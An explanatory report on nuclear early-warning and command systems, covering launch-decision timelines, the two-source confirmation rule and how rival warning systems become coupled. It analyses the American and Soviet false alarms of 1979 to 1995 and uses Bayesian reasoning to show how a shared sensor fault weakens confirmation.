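# Risks of linking automated decision systems across rival military command structures

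## How nuclear warning systems work and how rivals' systems become linked

Nuclear-armed states rely on automated equipment to detect a missile attack in time to respond. The satellites, radars and computers that detect and assess a possible attack make up a state's early-warning system. This system feeds into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, procedures and equipment that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. Rival states build these systems separately and guard them closely, and no direct machine-to-machine connection between the nuclear command systems of any two rivals is publicly known.

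Most links between rivals' warning systems are indirect. Each side watches the other's missiles, bombers and submarines, and adjusts its own forces to what it detects. An error inside one command can change how that command behaves, and the rival then treats the changed behaviour as evidence. As software takes over more of the detecting, assessing and recommending, these links can work faster and leave fewer people able to notice a mistake. How much harm a link can do depends on what happens between the first detection and a launch order, and on how long it takes.

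### From sensor to launch order

The United States has published more about this sequence than its rivals have. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components in the American system. They also describe its "always/never" requirement, under which a president's launch order must always get through and no weapon may ever go off without one.

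Suppose a missile is launched from a silo in Russia. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its exhaust during the boost phase, while the engine is still burning, and report the launch within minutes. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China's newer satellites detect a launch within 90 seconds, and the alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Once the missile is coasting, ground radars track it along its path. The American radars are in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom.

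Officers and computers must then decide what the sensors have found. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The instruction divides the work into detection (picking out a launch from background noise such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (working out whether it threatens anyone the United States protects) and notification (passing the result to command centres). Operators can tune the system to produce fewer spurious reports, but Strategic Command concedes that the potential for these "can never be eliminated". For an attack on North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, validates the warning for both governments.

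If the warning stands, the US president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary and the country's most senior officers, who describe the possible attack and explain the options. According to the Congressional Research Service, the decision is the president's alone and needs nobody's agreement. The president chooses from prepared war plans, confirms his identity with codes on a card he carries, and sends the order. Launch crews receive a short message with the plan, the time and authorisation codes, which they compare with codes in their safes, according to the explainer *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, archived in 2017. Bruce Blair, an expert on American command and control quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), noted that the order cannot be reversed once sent.

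If the president wants to fire before an incoming missile lands, the whole sequence has to fit inside the missile's flight time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia. A missile from a submarine nearer the coast might take half that, and Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, allowed only 10 minutes for one fired at an air base from just offshore. Estimates of how long American crews need to fire silo missiles after receiving the order range from one to two minutes. Subtracting that from the flight time gives an upper limit on the time for every other step.

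| | Land-based missile from Russia | Missile from a submarine near the US coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | about 30 minutes | about 10 to 15 minutes |
| Time for crews to fire US silo missiles | 1 to 2 minutes | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Most that can remain for detection, assessment, conference and decision | 28 to 29 minutes | 8 to 14 minutes |

The president gets only a fraction of the time shown in the bottom row. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service put the time for taking in the warning, weighing the options and choosing one at under 10 minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two to three minutes at best for weighing options, after subtracting the time needed to confirm that an attack is real. The figures differ partly because they include different things, and both are estimates from outside the system. The Arms Control Association, in *Strengthening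 Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, accepts that the procedure on paper leaves enough time for every step. That may be true for a 30-minute flight. If the early steps took as long against a submarine-launched missile as they do in Lewis's timeline, the president would have no time to decide.

The pressure to launch quickly comes mainly from silo missiles, which sit at known locations where an attacker can destroy them. Submarines at sea are hidden, and Carter observed that they need neither rapid communications nor reliable warning to do their job. Their crews also take longer to fire, 12 minutes according to Brown and Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. A president willing to lose the silos could wait and retaliate later. Waiting lowers the chance of retaliating against a false alarm, but if the alarm is true, the country absorbs a nuclear strike first, according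 to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*

### Two kinds of warning and the two-source rule

Everything described so far is tactical warning, which is sensor evidence that an attack has already begun. Strategic warning is intelligence that an adversary may be preparing to attack, such as reports of unusual troop movements or of many submarines leaving port. It may give leaders hours or days, rather than the minutes that tactical warning gives. In practice, the boundary between the two is not always clear. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed defines strategic warning as notice, minutes to days beforehand, that hostilities "may be imminent". Herb Lin, who reviewed the analysis, objected that this wording could cover both a missile already in flight and a judgment based mostly on non-technical signs.

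Leaders usually act on strategic warning by changing the alert level, the degree of readiness ordered for military forces. When they raise it, crews move closer to their aircraft, commanders disperse mobile launchers, and submarines put to sea. All of this makes the force harder to destroy, and a rival can see much of it.

Tactical warning has its own safeguard, a two-source rule that requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. Americans call it dual phenomenology, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the official definition: two independent sources "using different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellite sensors". Solar glare can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo, so both sensors are much less likely to be wrong at once than either one alone. The rule delays confirmation, because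 radar cannot detect the missile until it has climbed into the radar's field of view. It also protects only the part of the chain where the two sources are separate. Both data streams eventually pass through the same computers and command posts, where faults have caused false alarms before.

### Launch on warning and who practises it

Launch on warning means firing one's missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. American officials prefer the term "launch under attack" and treat it as distinct. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) notes the distinction but uses the broader term, "launch on warning", for the American posture. That seems right here, since the option Lewis describes (firing American missiles after Russian ones have left their silos but before they arrive) meets the definition.

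A president has the option of launching on warning of an attack, but critics and defenders of this option disagree about whether a president would feel free to decline it. Critics argue that the time pressure could start a war by accident. Defenders reply, according to the Congressional Research Service, that a president can always wait and would be unlikely, even given current relations, to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. Their argument is weaker in a crisis, when strategic warning has already led officials to expect an attack and the same data would look more convincing.

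Russia holds a similar posture, as far as outsiders can tell. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that both Russia and the United States keep large numbers of silo missiles, and warning systems that would let them launch before an attack destroys the silos. Both governments call this necessary and stabilising.

China's nuclear posture is changing. China says it keeps its forces at a "moderate" level of alert, and Kristensen and colleagues think it stores nearly all of its roughly 620 warheads apart from their launchers. Outside analysts describe six stages between everyday readiness and a launch, which give China's leaders several opportunities to stop. Three successive classes of preparation bring missile bases to full readiness, a preparatory order then sends mobile units to their launch sites, and a formal order from the Central Military Commission,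 the top military body, authorises use.

The US Department of Defense believes that China is now adding a faster option, which Chinese texts call early-warning counterstrike. As evidence, China has launched more infrared satellites and built large radars that could confirm the satellites' warnings. In December 2024 it also fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as this posture would require. The Department of Defense also thinks China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos. The evidence also includes doctrine, since a 2013 military textbook quoted by Cheng says that China can launch once it has truly ascertained that enemy nuclear missiles are on their way, and before they explode. Beijing has not officially acknowledged this posture.

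Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious. They found no widespread loading of the silos in commercial satellite images, though they say it may have happened unobserved. They think China's satellites, silos and drills could equally be for dispersing forces and launching quickly in a crisis, without any plan to fire on warning alone. China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first. A counterstrike on warning would keep that promise if the warning were true, but if it were false, China would have struck first without intending to.

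It is harder to establish whether China applies a two-source rule than whether it owns two kinds of sensor. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably lacks a robust one. They point to Chinese research on fusion, in which machine-learning software combines measurements from several sensors into a single result. Fusion averages out noise and keeps working when one sensor fails, but an officer who receives only the fused result cannot check whether radar and infrared agreed independently. Richter and Tom base their inference on open technical journals and the absence of public discussion of safeguards, and they say that high confidence is not possible. A Chinese officer could well have access to both readings.

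### Loose and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of disasters in power stations, chemical plants and other hazardous industries, the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished tightly coupled systems from loosely coupled ones. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance in one part quickly reaches the others, with little slack to stop it. A loosely coupled system allows time to notice a fault, or some way of working around it. Perrow held that serious accidents are hardest to prevent in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex, because parts interact in ways the operators did not foresee and there is no time to work out what is happening.

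Motorway traffic is an everyday example of linkage without a physical connection, because each driver reacts to the brake lights ahead. The length of the gap between cars determines whether that reaction dies out or grows. If one driver brakes for a plastic bag when the gaps are long, the drivers behind need at most to ease off. The same tap on the brakes can cause a pile-up fifty metres back when cars are travelling nose to tail.

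Hayes recalls that specialists in the 1980s took some comfort from the regional structure of American command, which they compared to the Olympic rings. The commands touched but ran largely on their own, so an error at the edge of one would fade before it reached the others. Hayes argues that a centralised global warning system has since removed much of that protection. The 2011 instruction offers some support for this argument. Regional commanders, who may face short-range missiles with very brief flight times, accept more false reports in exchange for speed, while strategic warning of an attack on North America is supposed to be nearly free of error. Yet both networks use the same infrared satellites and the same ground station in Colorado. Hayes's larger claim, that a regional event could escalate within seconds or minutes, is a judgment about the instruction, which may since have been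 superseded and which keeps the two networks formally separate.

Coupling can tighten when a false report would be most dangerous. In peacetime, an operator at a regional warning station has to take two separate actions to release a missile report, a precaution against sending one by mistake. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one action.

### Four kinds of link between rivals

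The same question of slack arises between countries. Rivals' systems can become linked in four ways, and a real crisis would probably involve several at once.

Mutual observation is the oldest link between rivals' systems. Each side's sensors and analysts mainly watch the other's forces, so a precaution on one side becomes strategic warning on the other. Carter described American bombers and airborne command posts taking off on warning so that missiles could not catch them on the ground. The other side might find this hard to tell from preparation for an attack. The political scientist Paul Bracken even treated the two superpowers' alert systems as one. Carter also offered a deliberately simple model of how errors add up when each side must read the other correctly. The Soviet Union makes a limited attack, American sensors and leaders interpret it, American forces answer in kind, and Soviet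 sensors and leaders interpret the answer and stop. Carter arbitrarily gave each step that could fail a 10 per cent chance of failing. With eight such steps, the chance that all go right is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. The model shows that a sequence of fairly reliable steps can be unreliable overall, though treating the steps as independent is generous if one shock can upset several of them.

Shared inputs link rivals even when neither is watching the other. If both depend on the same commercial satellite images, the same public data or similar AI models, one flaw can mislead both at once, and each may then take the other's reaction as confirmation. Something similar already happens with estimates of warhead numbers. Kristensen and colleagues warn of an echo chamber in which government and private reports build on each other's estimates, sometimes without the reader knowing.

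The two sides' systems also become linked through automated response rules, which are instructions fixed in advance that make a machine act, or propose an act, when a condition is met. Suppose one side's software recommends dispersing launchers whenever the other side's bombers leave their bases, and the other side's software recommends launching bombers whenever launchers disperse. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they form a feedback loop, in which each side's reaction triggers the other's. Requiring a person to approve each step slows this loop somewhat, provided that person has time to doubt the recommendation. Strategic Command's stated aim, according to the Congressional Research Service, is to use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out. Whether faster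 advice gives that person more time to think, or only brings the decision forward, depends on how commanders use the time saved.

Data exchange by agreement is the only link that governments create on purpose. China notified the United States and France, but not Japan, before it tested a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024. The hot line between Washington and Moscow carries messages between leaders. Such channels pass information from people to people, and their designers have sometimes deliberately kept them slow. In 1985 the hot line used teletype and was about to add fax for charts and maps. Carter reported that officials had repeatedly rejected proposals for voice or video because they feared that live contact between leaders in a crisis would cause misunderstanding.

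## False alarms in American and Russian early warning

In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American warning officers held about seven conference calls a day to discuss reports from their warning system. Nearly all the calls were routine, and only four brought in senior officers. These counts come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), which the two senators wrote after the Senate Armed Services Committee asked them to investigate several false alarms (warnings of attack when no attack is under way).

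The calls linked NORAD in Colorado with the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and silo missiles. In a missile display conference, the duty officers looked at the data. If there seemed to be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, and commanders began to protect their forces, for example by launching airborne command posts. A missile attack conference would have included the president.

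| Type of conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | senior officers, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | all senior officials, including the president | 0 | 0 |

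Routine calls concerned events such as natural heat sources that resembled a rocket plume, changes in a sensor's position, and Soviet missile tests. In *False Missile Alerts*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown (1980) told President Jimmy Carter that there were 50 to 60 such calls a year. Duty officers quickly dismissed most of them, but a few lasted long enough for Strategic Air Command to send crews to their aircraft. No comparable Soviet or Russian count is public.

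Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast mistook a falling rocket body for a missile fired from a submarine. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted impact time passed. In March 1980, the Soviet navy fired training missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and one of them at first appeared able to reach Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) recorded that the conference lasted five minutes and ended when the missiles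 came down in Kamchatka.

The remaining two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, came from faults in NORAD's own computers. NORAD told the senators such faults happened only two or three times a year, although nobody had kept records before June 1980. If that is roughly right, computer faults made up a tiny share of the errors but caused half the alarms that reached senior officers. One reason may be that a computer fault can put a full-scale attack on the screen, while a stray object usually looks like a missile or two. One exception came in October 1960, when a radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as dozens of Soviet missiles, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

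### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the warning screens at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain. The computers automatically passed it to command posts in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

Many accounts, including *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), blame the false alarm at NORAD on a training tape loaded by mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, calls that version a distortion. NORAD was using simulation software to test its new computers, and the simulated attack somehow crossed into the regular display. After four months of investigation, the NORAD commander, General James Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer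 or both had caused it.

During a NORAD false alarm in 1979, screens showed about 1,400 approaching missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes a secret memo in which Brown explained the episode to Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack wasn't real. But satellites and radars also sent data straight to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, where officers noticed within a minute that the data did not match the display. For example, the display showed more than 200 approaching submarine-launched missiles, while working radars detected none.

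Brown wrote that officers rejected the warning in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data lasted three minutes and that NORAD reached its verdict after eight. The six- and eight-minute figures may differ because they measure the time to different decisions.

Accounts of how the nuclear forces reacted conflict more seriously. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. According to Gulf News, the *New York Times* reported a "low level alert" at missile bases. But Brown told Carter, in a secret memo written within two weeks, that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for nuclear forces. The memo is probably the best evidence of what commanders ordered, though Brown was also defending his own department.

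### June 1980: the 46-cent chip

NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to test the lines. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending.

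The fault first appeared on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the reserve centre's screen showed 9,000. A fault that inserted random twos does not explain the 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began looking for the cause. Six days later the fault returned and lasted much longer. Pavel Podvig (2023), an arms-control analyst who runs the research project Russian Nuclear Forces, reconstructed the night of 3 June from official accounts that disagree in places. The times are approximate and in Washington time.

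| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | The command sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | The screen has cleared, and crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
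| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The threat assessment conference ends |
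| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The president's airborne command post also taxied into position, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Department of Defense, but the senior watch officer told its crew to wait.

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had reported no missiles, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different posts saw different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed. The alarm still lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, and the timeline supports him, because the conference led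 to an aircraft taking off 11 minutes after NORAD had judged the information false.

The error recurred on 6 June, after NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to reproduce and trace it. NORAD had also installed software to catch the bad messages, but the software missed them. Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines a second time. The duty officers ended their conference four minutes after the first false display, but Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for another 13 minutes.

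Brown's tone had changed since November. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he told Carter that the situation was very serious and that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. The chip was still only the probable cause. In July, Brown reported that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

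The best-known story from these months is hard to date. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979 in its 2012 collection. After more documents came out, Kimball changed the date to 3 June 1980 but still blamed the simulated attack, which happened in November. June looks more likely, though the evidence doesn't settle it. The time of night matches, Odom was listening to the Pentagon's call that night, and the figure 2,200 contains only digits that the faulty chip was producing.

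### September 1983: Petrov's five missiles

The Soviet Union put its Oko early-warning satellites into service in late 1982 although the system was not fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, alarms went off in the bunker near Moscow that monitored the satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who normally worked on the software, was in command. A red button pulsed on his panel and the word "Start" flashed, according to The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999). The computer reported one American missile, then four more.

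The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and the sensors would pick up less sunlight reflected from clouds. Forden and colleagues point out that this did not always work. Reflected sunlight is the usual explanation for the 1983 alarm.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the computer's warning. He thought the United States would open a war with a barrage, since five missiles could not cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. But radar detects missiles later than satellites do, so the lack of radar confirmation was at first only weak evidence of a false alarm.

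Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Kimball writes that he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. In Podvig's account for Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), Petrov telephoned the command centre above him and insisted that the alarm was false. In that version his superiors knew about the alarm and could have overruled him, so his judgement was not the only safeguard against a launch. Podvig still calls the act brave, because the satellites' designers took particular pride in leaving the assessment to computers, and Petrov could not know what his superiors would do. The date is also uncertain, since one semi-official Russian history places the episode in July, perhaps by mistake. No minute-by-minute record like the American one has become public, and there is no public evidence that Soviet forces moved in response.

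### January 1995: a research rocket over Norway

Shortly before sunrise on 25 January 1995, NASA and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radars correctly detected the rocket but could not identify its type.

Forden and colleagues worked out why the Norwegian research rocket launched in 1995 resembled a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile, on Russian radar. The radars had too little resolution to measure much beyond speed and height. The rocket's first two stages fell away below the radar horizon. The third also burned out below the horizon, but momentum carried the empty stage into view, where it trailed the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then climbed at about the speed and height of a Trident in its second stage, and the nose cone came off at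 a similar point.

The rocket could have alarmed the radar crews even though it was heading away from Russia, because its path crossed the route that American silo missiles would take to Moscow. A Trident missile there could blind the radars with high-altitude nuclear explosions just before a larger attack.

The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who later said that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system, according to Kimball. Russian officers reportedly tracked the rocket for about 10 minutes before ending the alert. Forden and colleagues think satellites reassured them. Russia had a full set of Oko satellites watching the American silos, and none showed a launch. But Russia had no reliable way to check for submarine-launched missiles, and a Trident fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than 10 minutes after radar first saw it. In a real attack, tracking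 the missile for that long might have left no time for a decision. The Russian government never released official details, so much of this account is inferred from physics and satellite orbits.

### What caught the errors

In both American computer alarms, the fault lay downstream of the sensors. Officers compared the processed data with satellite and radar data that had reached them separately, which exposed the error within a minute or so. The two-source rule helped Petrov less because the fault was in the satellite system itself and the second kind of sensor could detect missiles only later. In 1995, the second source could rule out one kind of attack but could not detect another.

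This protection depends on whether officers can see the raw data and are willing to trust it. Podvig is struck by how much weight officers gave in June 1980 to a screen of random numbers while the sensors showed nothing. He asks what would happen if the screen displayed an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. A call to NORAD might not help if NORAD did not know how the system had reached its result.

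Implausible numbers also helped expose false alarms. Random twos made no sense as an attack, and neither did five missiles. Implausibility is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because test scenarios are written to look plausible, and NORAD's staff could not dismiss one on sight in November 1979. The 1995 rocket shows the limits of Petrov's reasoning, since a single missile caused alarm because it could have been the start of a larger attack.

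Political calm was not necessary for a false alarm to end safely, at least in these cases. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes tensions in 1979 as low and says this made officers sceptical from the start, but the National Security Archive describes relations that had already worsened over the previous year. By June 1980 Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, and duty officers still dismissed the data quickly. Petrov's alarm came in a period of high tension over new missiles in Europe, as Forden and colleagues note. None of the four incidents happened while the two sides' forces were confronting each other, but false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also ended without a launch.

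Time mattered in all four incidents because the continued absence of missiles was evidence that the alarm was false. In October 1979, the duty officer was reassured partly because the predicted time of impact passed, one of two things that reassured him. A country that waits that long cannot launch on warning.

### What the near misses prove

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan treated the American false alarms as the "normal accidents" that Perrow expected of complex, tightly coupled systems. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan argued that the alarms were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system, and that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals because they had convinced themselves the system was foolproof. He added that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile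 tests or a political crisis that put officers on edge.

Hart and Goldwater, however, concluded in 1980 that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people recognised the machines' errors and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They called it prudent to send the bomber crews to their aircraft, since starting the engines still left many decisions for senior leaders to make before an attack. Peter Huessy, a defence consultant who supports keeping American silo missiles, relies on this conclusion in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* to argue that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated". He stresses that no missile attack conference has ever taken place.

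The record after each repair supports Sagan. In the memo that Odom and colleagues passed on, Brown had assured Carter that new rules had made it impossible for the November error to recur. Four months later it recurred twice in a milder form. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a radar computer treated a simulated target as real on 5 March 1980, and the next day an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly and sent out test data as real. No forces reacted, partly because NORAD had warned everyone about the second test beforehand. The June alarms came from a message intended to make the lines more reliable, and the 6 June alarm occurred while NORAD was trying to diagnose the previous one.

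Reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditors, show that warnings had been ignored. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds. After the November alarm, the Air Force built a test site for $16 million. The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes eight contractors working through four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. GAO had told the Air Force of serious problems in 1978, but the Air Force accepted the deficient system anyway in September 1979, according to later GAO testimony. In 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring.

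Still, the auditors judged the November and June failures preventable, which doesn't fit perfectly with Sagan's theory that such accidents are normal. A defender of the theory could answer that the problem is organisations' failure to prevent preventable accidents. NORAD and Strategic Air Command also learned more than Sagan's account suggests. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980. It changed the format of its test message and added a screen showing what it sent out. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. It changed the instruction so that, under most conditions, he would first compare the sensors' data with NORAD's. Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alerts.

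Hart and Goldwater's verdict is strongest on the narrow question of whether the United States nearly launched in June 1980, because there is no evidence that anyone with authority over nuclear weapons came close to ordering an attack. Even on this question, officials did not all agree. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The absence of a missile attack conference is also weaker evidence than Huessy suggests. Odom thought the duty officer in October 1979 should technically have raised the alarm to a level that would have brought in Brzezinski and Brown, and according to Gates, Brzezinski was about to ring the president without any such conference.

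The senators were less confident than the people who now quote them. They described an "air of confusion" after officers rejected the data on 3 June, asked whether crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray information, and expected more false alarms.

The four safe outcomes alone also can't distinguish a sound system from a dangerous one. If each incident had carried a one-in-five chance of ending in a launch, which is probably far too high, all four would still have ended safely about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). How people behaved and what happened after the repairs are better evidence. On that evidence, the safeguards coped with the alarms they faced, but the organisations were poor at predicting the next fault. Sagan's claim that a crisis would have made the same alarms much more dangerous is plausible, but it can't be tested with these incidents.

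Both readings also leave out the Soviet side. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that America's top leaders had not known about the warning. The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". It is not clear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the fighters and the command aircraft taking off, or whether Moscow learned of the alarm only from the newspapers. In 1980, journalists asked a US defense official whether another American alert might set off a chain reaction among Soviet duty officers. He would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet Union had the same safeguards.

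## How much a second warning should count

Duty officers who see one alarm look for another to confirm it. How much the confirmation is worth depends on how likely an attack was beforehand and on how often the sensors go wrong, separately or together. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines these quantities. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

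odds of attack after an alarm = odds before the alarm × (chance of an alarm if an attack is under way ÷ chance of an alarm if none is)

Engineers can get a fair idea of the fraction in brackets from testing. The odds before the alarm are harder to estimate because there is no record of nuclear missile attacks to count. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats such probabilities as degrees of belief and accepts that estimates based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy".

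### One alarm, then two

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a satellite system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the hours without an attack, or about nine times a year. An alarm is 990 times as likely in an hour with an attack as in an hour without one (0.99 ÷ 0.001), so each alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 990.

Now suppose there is a crisis, and officers put the odds of an attack in any given hour at 1 to 10,000. After one alarm the odds are 990 to 10,000, or a probability of about 9 per cent. The probability is still low because real attacks are much rarer than the sensor's mistakes. In ten million hours like this, there would be about 1,000 attacks, and the satellites would catch 990 of them but also produce about 10,000 false alarms.

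If a radar with the same error rates also gives an alarm, and its errors are independent of the satellites' errors, the odds of an attack increase by another factor of 990. The probability of attack is then about 99 per cent, which is the argument for the two-source rule.

A radar that detects nothing also provides evidence, provided it is working and any missiles should already be in view. It would miss only 1 per cent of attacks, so detecting nothing divides the odds of an attack by about 100 and lowers the probability from 9 per cent to 0.1 per cent. This is why empty sensor screens were strong evidence against an attack in June 1980. A sensor that does not cover the threatened area provides no such reassurance. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers* reports that Russia had only one working early-warning satellite in November 2015.

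### When one fault triggers both sensors

This result depends heavily on the sensors being independent. Suppose some faults affect both sensors, so that when the first alarm is false, the second is also false 20 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of attack by only 4.95 (0.99 ÷ 0.20), and the probability of attack in the crisis is about 33 per cent. An operator who assumes the sensors are independent would still put it at 99 per cent.

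| What the officer has seen | Probability of attack in a crisis (odds beforehand 1 to 10,000) | Probability of attack in peacetime (odds beforehand 1 to 10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% | 0.01% |
| Two alarms, independent sensors | 99% | 9% |
| Two alarms, sensors with a shared fault | 33% | 0.05% |

In peacetime even two independent alarms are probably false. With the shared fault, the chance of a real attack is about 1 in 2,000.

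Even a much weaker link between the sensors would mislead the operator. If the second alarm accompanied only 1 per cent of false first alarms, the crisis figure would be 91 per cent, and the operator would be nine times as likely to be wrong as it seemed. Extra sensors don't help if the same fault sets them all off, and even ten would leave the probability at about a third or slightly below.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. According to a summary by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), Carter argued in 1987 that redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports on the same day, but warned that a system whose sensors share a way of failing "may defeat itself".

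The two-source rule does not cover faults downstream of the sensors, such as the 1980 chip failure. Barrett points out that it also fails when both sensors are right about the rocket but the mistake is about its purpose. If the United States put conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles and fired one at a third country, Russian satellites and radars might both correctly detect an American missile launch. Their agreement would confirm the launch, but not whether the missile carried a nuclear weapon or was the start of a larger attack.

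Backup equipment can have the same weakness. Alan Borning, in *Breakthrough* (edited by Gromyko and Hellman, 1988), describes the space shuttle's flight computers, four of which ran the same software while a fifth ran a different system as a backup. The first launch was delayed because an earlier repair had left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would start up out of step with each other, a fault that a single computer could not have had. Warning tools built on the same AI model could also share errors, even if different organisations ran them.

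Separate sensor feeds exposed NORAD's computer faults in 1979 and 1980, but comparing those feeds with NORAD's assessments could not have exposed a sensor error, because both relied on the same sensors.

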